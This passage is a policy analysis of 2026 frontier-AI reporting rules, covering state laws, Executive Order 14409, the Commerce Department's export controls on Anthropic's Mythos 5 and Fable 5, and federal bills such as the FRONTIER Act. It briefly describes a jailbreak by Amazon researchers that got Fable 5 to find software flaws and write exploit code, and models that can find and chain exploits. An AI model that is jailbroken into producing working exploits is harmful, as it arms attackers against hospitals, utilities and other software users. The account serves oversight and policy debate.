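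A large foreign company may also have to appoint a local representative in South Korea.

Officials in New York and Illinois may first learn of the model's hacking ability from the public report, 40 days after the company discovered it. The confidential summaries would follow a month later. Neither state sets a deadline that runs from the discovery, so adding both states as recipients to California's system does not make the warning earlier. In South Korea, the timing depends on the ministry's notice and on whether the model meets its risk criteria.

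### The cost of overlapping duties

Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market think tank, complains that AI companies face a growing number of state rules with different definitions, thresholds, deadlines and penalties. It warns that a company could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity, and that the cost would hurt start-ups most.

For frontier models, this is largely hypothetical. California, New York and Illinois define frontier models and catastrophic risk the same way. A start-up with revenue below $500 million does not have to register, hire an auditor or send internal-use summaries to any of the three states.

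New York and Illinois both accept a system card as the transparency report, so a single card could meet the reporting requirement in all three states if its risk summaries were machine-readable. The internal-use summaries require 12 submissions a year across the three states, but a company could write four and send each one to all three. Even if every submission took an employee a full week, the total would be about 480 hours a year, a trivial cost for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

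The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says the three states have essentially created a national framework. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice.

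The complaint is more convincing where the requirements differ. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of New York's provisions as a marked departure from California's. The states' requirements could differ even more if New York uses its power to write new rules. Only Illinois requires the audit, which is likely to cost far more than the summaries. South Korea's ministry also wants a separate account of a company's risk work, and the company must first find out whether its model meets the ministry's criteria.

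A future federal standard might replace some of these duties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says that New York, like California, would accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its incident reports but not its other requirements. Illinois would accept compliance in place of the whole act, but only if the standard also required comparable risk assessments and outside audits.

Sending the same summary to several offices also makes it easier to steal, because a foreign spy who wanted a confidential account of an unreleased model's hacking abilities would need to break into only one of them. However, a second set of officials might notice a danger that the first had missed. A single secure filing that all the states could read would save companies some work and leave fewer copies to steal, but neither New York's law nor Illinois's creates one.

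## The 2026 US executive order and the controls on Mythos and Fable

After President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, no general federal rule required AI developers to tell the US government what their models could do. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic told officials anyway, because it had a model that could find and exploit flaws in the world's most widely used software. Within three months of the public announcement, the government had ordered a voluntary system for such warnings, imposed controls that took two Anthropic models offline, and asked OpenAI to hold back a release.

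### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

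An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits.

Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first.

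Anthropic had already briefed senior officials on the model's offensive and defensive abilities "prior to any external release", a spokesperson said, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The spokesperson gave no date, but many partners had been using the model for several weeks by April 7. If the statement is accurate, the first briefing took place in March or earlier. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI security with the heads of the main AI companies about a week before the announcement. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell also called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, later explaining the company's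 position that "the government has to know about this stuff".

Some agencies could do much more with Anthropic's early warning than others. Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for cyber defence, which helps organisations such as banks and power plants defend their networks. A briefing tells officials that a danger exists, but they need the model itself to search their own systems for flaws. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still could not use the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) could, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and was fighting the company in court. CISA went about two months without full access, until around June, and Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had still not told it how to use the model.

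### Testing agreements and a withdrawn draft

The Commerce Department already had a way to examine models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had held testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements. These allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Officials need such versions because testers learn little about whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try.

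The agreements were voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the earlier ones left out some frontier developers and did not make the testing transparent to the public.

The White House then drafted an executive order that would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before their developers shared them with other trusted partners. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed it, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026). He worried that it could shrink the American lead over China. PPC Land (2026), which describes the leaked draft in detail, says Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, reportedly opposed parts of it, while OpenAI reportedly supported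 it. Some critics thought the 90-day wait would delay products, and others thought it could prevent companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests, such as Britain.

Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* found it largely similar to the leaked version, but the maximum period had fallen from 90 days to 30. Thirty days may be enough to test a model but is probably too short to fix the flaws the model finds. In mid-April, 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had discovered still had no fix, according to Cyber Daily.

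### What Executive Order 14409 says

The White House's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The departments also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

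Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Suppose a developer discovers on January 20 that its new model can break into well-defended networks. It asks the government whether the model is covered by the order and learns on February 1 that it is. If the developer gives officials access that day and they use all 30 days allowed for review, trusted partners such as power companies can have the model from March 3. The order sets no date for anyone else, so the public could wait much longer or never get the model. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order does not define a trusted partner or say how long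 the partners' head start may last, so descriptions of a 30-day review before *public* release are wrong.

The trigger is narrower than the one in the 2023 order because it concerns only cyber capabilities. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also very good at hacking. The 30 days are counted back from a planned release, so the period would never start for a dangerous model that a company kept for internal use. The order also sets no deadline for reporting an alarming test result. The Congressional Research Service adds that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract spies.

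The order is better than most AI reporting rules at giving officials a way to act on a warning. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies to check reported software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes. It also directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. California's SB 53 gives no such instructions to an official who learns of a similar danger from a company's confidential summary.

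Section 3, which contains the benchmark and the framework, ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause, which was also in the May draft, limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order was signed.

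### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test those safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

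At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees in the United States, access to Mythos or Fable without a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply, and PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened prosecution. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

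The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the exploit code, including Anthropic's much less capable Haiku 4.5. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and officials could reasonably have feared that the same jailbreak would work for more dangerous requests. But if Anthropic's tests were sound, the controls cut foreigners off from abilities they could get just as easily from a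 Chinese model.

The government had known about the underlying abilities since the spring. In June it learned that a safeguard could fail. Executive Order 14409 has no trigger for that, because its benchmark measures what a model can do. A duty on Anthropic to report its models' capabilities would not have produced the information either, because it came from another company's researchers.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

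The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security, the department has used such notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

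The second ground fits the letter badly, because a rule about the intelligence services of particular countries does not obviously justify requiring a licence for every foreigner, including a Canadian lawyer who uses the model to draft contracts. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but calls the worldwide scope unprecedented.

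A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A user abroad sends Fable 5 a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had treated this kind of remote software use as not being an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that authority. The withdrawn 2025 rule on model weights had not covered remote use.

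Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can train a copy of a model by asking it enough questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. Export rules restrict giving controlled source code to a foreigner in the United States. They do not restrict giving that person object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make sharing its answers one. This is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, although copying a model through its answers may be a bigger practical danger than reconstructing old software.

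An article in Lawfare, written before the letter became public, said the government's case had at least a "facially plausible" legal framework. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). He may be right about "is informed" notices, which are meant to be fast.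 But Commerce's letter also relied on the Act's provision for emerging technologies, and the members had asked about the process for that provision.

### How the controls ended

| Date in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | A small number of trusted partners | The public |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | US organisations that the government had approved | No customers |
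| July 1 | Restored, with wider access for partners still under discussion | The public |

In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

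Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said it blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

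Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any future model that materially advanced the frontier in an area relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments go further than Executive Order 14409 because they extend beyond cyber capabilities and include safeguard failures. But they bind only one company, and Anthropic made them while negotiating for the return of its main products. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

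Anthropic no longer needed a licence after Commerce lifted the controls, but it said it was still coordinating with the government before restoring Mythos 5 to its other partners at home and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. The company said it had shown the government the models' capabilities in advance and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The request followed concerns in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration would approve customers one at a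 time, and nobody outside the administration knew its criteria.

On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The wait had lasted twelve days, and OpenAI had accepted it before the voluntary framework existed. The company described the limited preview as a temporary step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process for later models.

The government finished the framework at the beginning of August. An official confirmed this on August 3 but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss it with companies the next day. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other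 governments. If it did, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the access that lets it test American models before release.

### What a secret threshold means for developers

A company can count its own training compute or look up a chemical on a list without outside help, but it cannot check its own model against a classified benchmark. It can use public cyber tests to guess at the result, but results vary a good deal from one test to another. Mythos Preview sometimes took over the AI Security Institute's simulated company network, but it never completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial equipment. That failure is hard to interpret because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer systems before it reached the equipment. A developer with similar results would not know which of them the NSA cared about.

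The developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered, and officials will presumably want to test the model. The order lets officials share their assessments "as appropriate", so the developer may learn that its model is covered but not how far it exceeds the threshold or which ability put it there.

There are sensible reasons for secrecy. A published benchmark would show hostile governments which kinds of attack the NSA fears most, and perhaps which ones American networks cannot withstand. Developers could also tune their models to score just below a known threshold.

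The uncertainty is probably manageable for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose staff talk to officials regularly, but a start-up may not realise that it ought to ask. The order does not penalise it for staying silent. However, as happened with the June letter, a developer can learn of the government's limits from a demand that takes effect the same evening. The four members of Congress asked what guidance developers could use to tell whether their systems might face similar restrictions, and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. The second question is especially hard to answer because the threshold is secret, so outsiders could not tell whether officials had treated Anthropic more harshly than its competitors while another part of the government was fighting it in court.

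Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, using an existing category for newly controlled technologies. The government could also keep the benchmark secret and publish a simpler rule for which developers should take it, such as a threshold of training compute. That rule would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained with less compute, but developers would know when to ask.

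### Voluntary notice or licensing

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the events of the summer turned voluntary notice into licensing without any act of Congress. The think tank accepts that no single step did this, but argues that officials now set the standards for new models, choose who gets them early and influence when they are released to the public. It adds that a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products overnight is unlikely to refuse a request. HSF Kramer, which advises companies, also concludes that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out of the voluntary system.

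The think tank also fears that officials could abuse the framework. In its hypothetical examples, they secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model when the president's family has invested in a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened, but while the framework stays secret, outsiders would struggle to find out if one did.

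The administration says that the framework is voluntary and that the order rules out licensing. It says the June controls addressed the specific risk of foreign intelligence services obtaining the models, and that Commerce withdrew the controls once it judged the safeguards adequate. But people who spoke to Axios for *They screwed us* (2026) said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology, and that this, combined with personality clashes, had led it to use a "blunt instrument" in haste.

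The Center for American Progress calls the controls a stark contradiction of the June order. This overstates the legal conflict, because the order's promise covers only its own section on frontier models and Commerce acted under older export laws. The criticism is stronger as a description of the practical effect, since Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days to offer Fable 5 to any foreigner. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company could lawfully have refused the request. Still, a government that approves a product's customers one at a time is doing much more than receiving notice. Both episodes came before the framework was finished, so they do not prove that the government now runs a permanent licensing system. The framework's text might settle the question, but outsiders cannot read it.

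The episode could also make people less open about reporting dangers. Anthropic had briefed the government early and let it test Fable's safeguards, but still lost both models. Other developers may volunteer less information as a result, even though silence would not have protected Anthropic, since the report that alarmed officials came from Amazon. A researcher who finds a minor jailbreak may also hesitate to report it if doing so could lead to a worldwide shutdown.

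Some critics want the government to have this power, provided it comes from a statute. On the day it switched its models off, Anthropic repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It thinks a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a veto by Congress. Just Security's article is more sceptical about making the current process mandatory. A few large developers are helping to design the rules, and the article warns that compulsion would entrench them against smaller competitors.

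The danger of entrenchment is a reason to write the rules in public, and it is at least as great with a secret framework that officials negotiate with the same companies. Speed is a harder problem for a statute. If a jailbreak gave the public a tool for attacking hospitals, officials might have to act within hours, before any court could weigh the evidence. A law could allow this but make the order expire after a week or two unless officials justified it to a judge. Lutnick's letter had no public expiry date, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department that had restricted them.

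## Bills and proposals for a federal reporting duty

Several politicians and organisations have drafted federal bills that would replace the voluntary arrangements of 2026 with a legal duty to report. The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone version of part of the broader Great American AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model in an emergency.

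### What developers would report

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Safety framework, internal-use summaries, yearly audit, registration |
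| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

The FRONTIER Act would cover some start-ups that California's revenue test excludes, because a company that has spent $2 billion on AI needs only about $17 million a year in revenue to count as large. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would still not count as large.

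At least every three months, a large developer would send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of "an assessment of catastrophic risks arising from internal use" of its models. Unlike California's similar rule, this could require the company to assess these risks every quarter. The Under Secretary would also have to review each summary, which California does not require of its officials.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as California's, but it also includes help with a "cyber weapon", even if a human directs the attack.

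Normally a developer would have to publish a report on a new model, including any catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, by the day outsiders can use it. A developer that shares the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons can postpone publication, but must still give the Under Secretary the report by that day. If this rule had applied when Anthropic gave its partners early access to Mythos Preview, Commerce would have received a written report when the access began, instead of relying on whatever Anthropic told officials in briefings. Anthropic could have avoided this only by showing that its partners were mainly evaluating the model, which the bill does not count as deployment.

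Developers could redact their public reports for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or national security, but would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. California lets them keep that copy without submitting it. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit, because one provision gives officials only a redacted version, while another seems to entitle them to the full text.

The rule against deception prohibits knowingly inaccurate statements in the public reports on new models but doesn't mention the confidential summaries. A company that falsified a summary would still risk prosecution under a general federal law that makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency.

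A large developer would need a current disclosure statement, renewed every year, to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. As in New York, the statement would contain nothing about the company's models. Failing to file would cost $10,000 a day. Breaking the reporting rules would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation, so a summary that was 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. Unlike California's fines, these penalties would also apply to frontier developers too small to count as large.

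### Licensed verifiers

None of these duties sets a deadline for developers to report an alarming test result. For very large developers, the bill instead relies on *independent verification organisations*, outside bodies that Commerce would license after checking their methods and independence from the AI industry. A verifier would examine the company's safeguards, including those for internal use, and report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It would judge whether, with those safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about that.

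A verifier would also have to report within seven days of concluding that new information or "emergent model capabilities" had invalidated one of its earlier findings. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

Testers at a very large developer might discover on January 20 that a model already in internal use can break into well-defended networks. If the verifier decides on January 27 that the company's safeguards are no longer adequate, the verifier's report is due by February 3, or its referral by January 30 if the danger is imminent. The quarterly summary might not arrive until the end of March. However, the seven days run from the verifier's conclusion, not the company's discovery. The company has to give the verifier access to information only on request, so a verifier that didn't ask the right question in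 January could miss the finding for months.

Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If Commerce and the companies used all the time allowed, the assessments would begin at least 18 months after the bill became law.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different framework that would also rely on private assessors, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories. It suggests that with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules would reduce the independence problem, but each company would still choose its own verifier.

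### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years but could only raise them, leaving any reduction to Congress. This limit is odd because the bill also requires the Under Secretary to consider better algorithms, which let developers reach the same ability with less compute. At the rate of progress that Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a developer could wait two years, train a model as dangerous as one at the compute threshold with an eighth of the compute, and would not have to report it.

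Because of the limit, small companies know that officials will not gradually extend the law to them. But the revenue and spending tests already exempt them from the most expensive duties, so Congress could let officials lower the compute threshold without imposing audits on every start-up.

### The power to suspend a model

Under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last at most 45 days. A final order could then replace it for 90 days at a time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for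 up to ten years.

If Commerce had used this power against Anthropic on June 12, 2026, it would have had to describe the danger and say what would end the order. Anthropic could have applied for a hearing by June 22, and Commerce would have had to rule by July 22. Without a final order, the suspension would have ended by July 27. Anthropic could also have asked Commerce to withdraw the order, and Commerce would have had to answer within 14 days. Courts could have reviewed a provisional order on its own only on constitutional grounds. This process would have been fairer than the letter Anthropic received, but not necessarily quicker, since the actual controls ended after 18 days.

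The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a present risk of distant harm, so the Secretary could suspend a model long before anybody was likely to misuse it. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, but normally couldn't consider the question until Commerce had issued a final order.

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not prevent another letter like the one in June, because Commerce could cite a different ground, that it was keeping a model from foreign intelligence services.

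### State laws and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. That would probably end the summaries that developers must send to California and, from January 2027, to New York and Illinois. The ban on enforcement suggests that Congress would mean to include existing laws, though a state could argue that a law already in force is not "new".

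States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases and regulate businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, including the confidential summaries, and could sue companies that broke the reporting rules. If many opted in, dozens of state offices would hold sensitive accounts of unreleased models.

In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed that pre-emption last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill sets no start or end date for pre-emption. Pre-emption would apparently begin as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a channel for the new summaries, so developers might not have to send regular summaries to anyone for up to six months.

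The bill made little visible progress in 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 16 Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date for a committee vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, probably this one, and said the vote might not happen until 2027 (Mark 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

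There was no public sign by early December that the House had voted on the FRONTIER Act. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the next Congress.

### The alternatives

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Later that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, released a plan covered in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* followed on December 4.

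| Proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Government's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Training with more than 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Can penalise release by a developer that has not cooperated with testing |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluator finds an imminent risk | Commerce Department, within 72 hours | Can ask a federal court to block the model |
| ARI's plan | Use of AI to develop new models | Federal government | A closer view of AI's role in development |
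| Future of Life Institute's act | Planned use or deployment of a dangerous AI system | Independent testers | Testing required first; outright ban on the most dangerous systems |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require developers to join an Energy Department evaluation programme and, on request, hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights. The department would learn far more from these than from a written summary, and it has experience with classified testing because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But if a developer had cooperated fully, the bill would give the department no power to block the model's release, even if it found the model extremely dangerous.

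ARI's trigger is unusual because it concerns how a company works. A developer whose AI systems do much of its research may improve its models faster than officials expect, and officials would not detect this by measuring the developer's compute or testing last month's model. A disclosure rule would have to specify how much AI use triggers disclosure, because nearly every leading laboratory already uses AI to write code.

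The Future of Life Institute has moved even further from simple notification. In 2024 it recommended independent audits in which auditors could block a release and developers would have to prove their systems suitable. Its new act would require testing before a system is used, which could catch dangerous models that never leave the company. Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would go further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

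### Two earlier designs

Two papers from 2024 proposed ways to share warnings without giving anyone the power to stop a model. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien and colleagues proposed that anyone who found a dangerous capability, whether a developer or an outside researcher, would report it to a central coordinator in government. The coordinator would assess the report and alert the defenders who could use it, such as the agencies that protect computer networks or public health.

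*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt and colleagues, made a broader proposal that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, through both voluntary arrangements and legal requirements. Developers could then learn from one another's discoveries, and officials could write better rules.

Governments have since adopted parts of both designs. The Treasury's clearinghouse, which Trump ordered in June 2026, resembles O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator, but it handles software flaws, not model capabilities. California has put some of Kolt and colleagues' ideas into law through its confidential summaries and public reports. The FRONTIER Act would give outsiders a larger role by letting licensed verifiers report new capabilities and any member of the public report an incident.

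The FRONTIER Act contains no requirement to warn defenders, such as hospital networks or software makers. The Commerce Department would have to restrict the reports to "personnel with a specific need to know". Officials could suspend the model, but another developer might release one with the same ability a few months later, and hospitals would still be vulnerable.

### Whether notice should come with a power to stop

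Anthropic's draft made this dispute public. Under the draft, Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that no other agency could suspend a model.

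Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim is probably right, since Commerce's June letter took effect the same evening without a judge's approval. But the FRONTIER Act would also close off some existing routes. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the government act first and defend its decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft would require it to convince a judge first. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so going to court need not be slow, but it would be risky if the evidence were a technical judgement officials had formed that afternoon.

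Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. According to Stanciuc, Charlie Bullock of LawAI said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz replies that circulating a bill still shows what a company would accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the pre-emption wording, which it called "not precise enough".

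The case for letting the government stop a release is simplest when no defence is ready. If a model could help an amateur make a pathogen for which no vaccine existed, officials who could only read the report would have to hope that the developer withheld the model. This power has support across party lines. Steve Bannon and 60 others, including other Trump allies, urged the president to have the government vet potentially dangerous systems before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

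However, a company that expects to lose a product if it reports frankly has a reason to test less or to describe the results more mildly. Scientists have a similar incentive under the 2026 pathogen policy. Officials can also misjudge a model or abuse their power over it. Notice alone would still let the government warn defenders and repair its own systems, which may be enough for most cyber capabilities.

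The incentive to hide results is a good reason to require outside testing but a weak reason to deny officials any emergency power, because a company can fear bad publicity or lawsuits as much as a suspension. A developer would also have less to fear from reporting an early warning sign if it expected a suspension only when serious harm was close. The FRONTIER Act could offer that assurance if its definition of "imminent" required the harm itself to be near.

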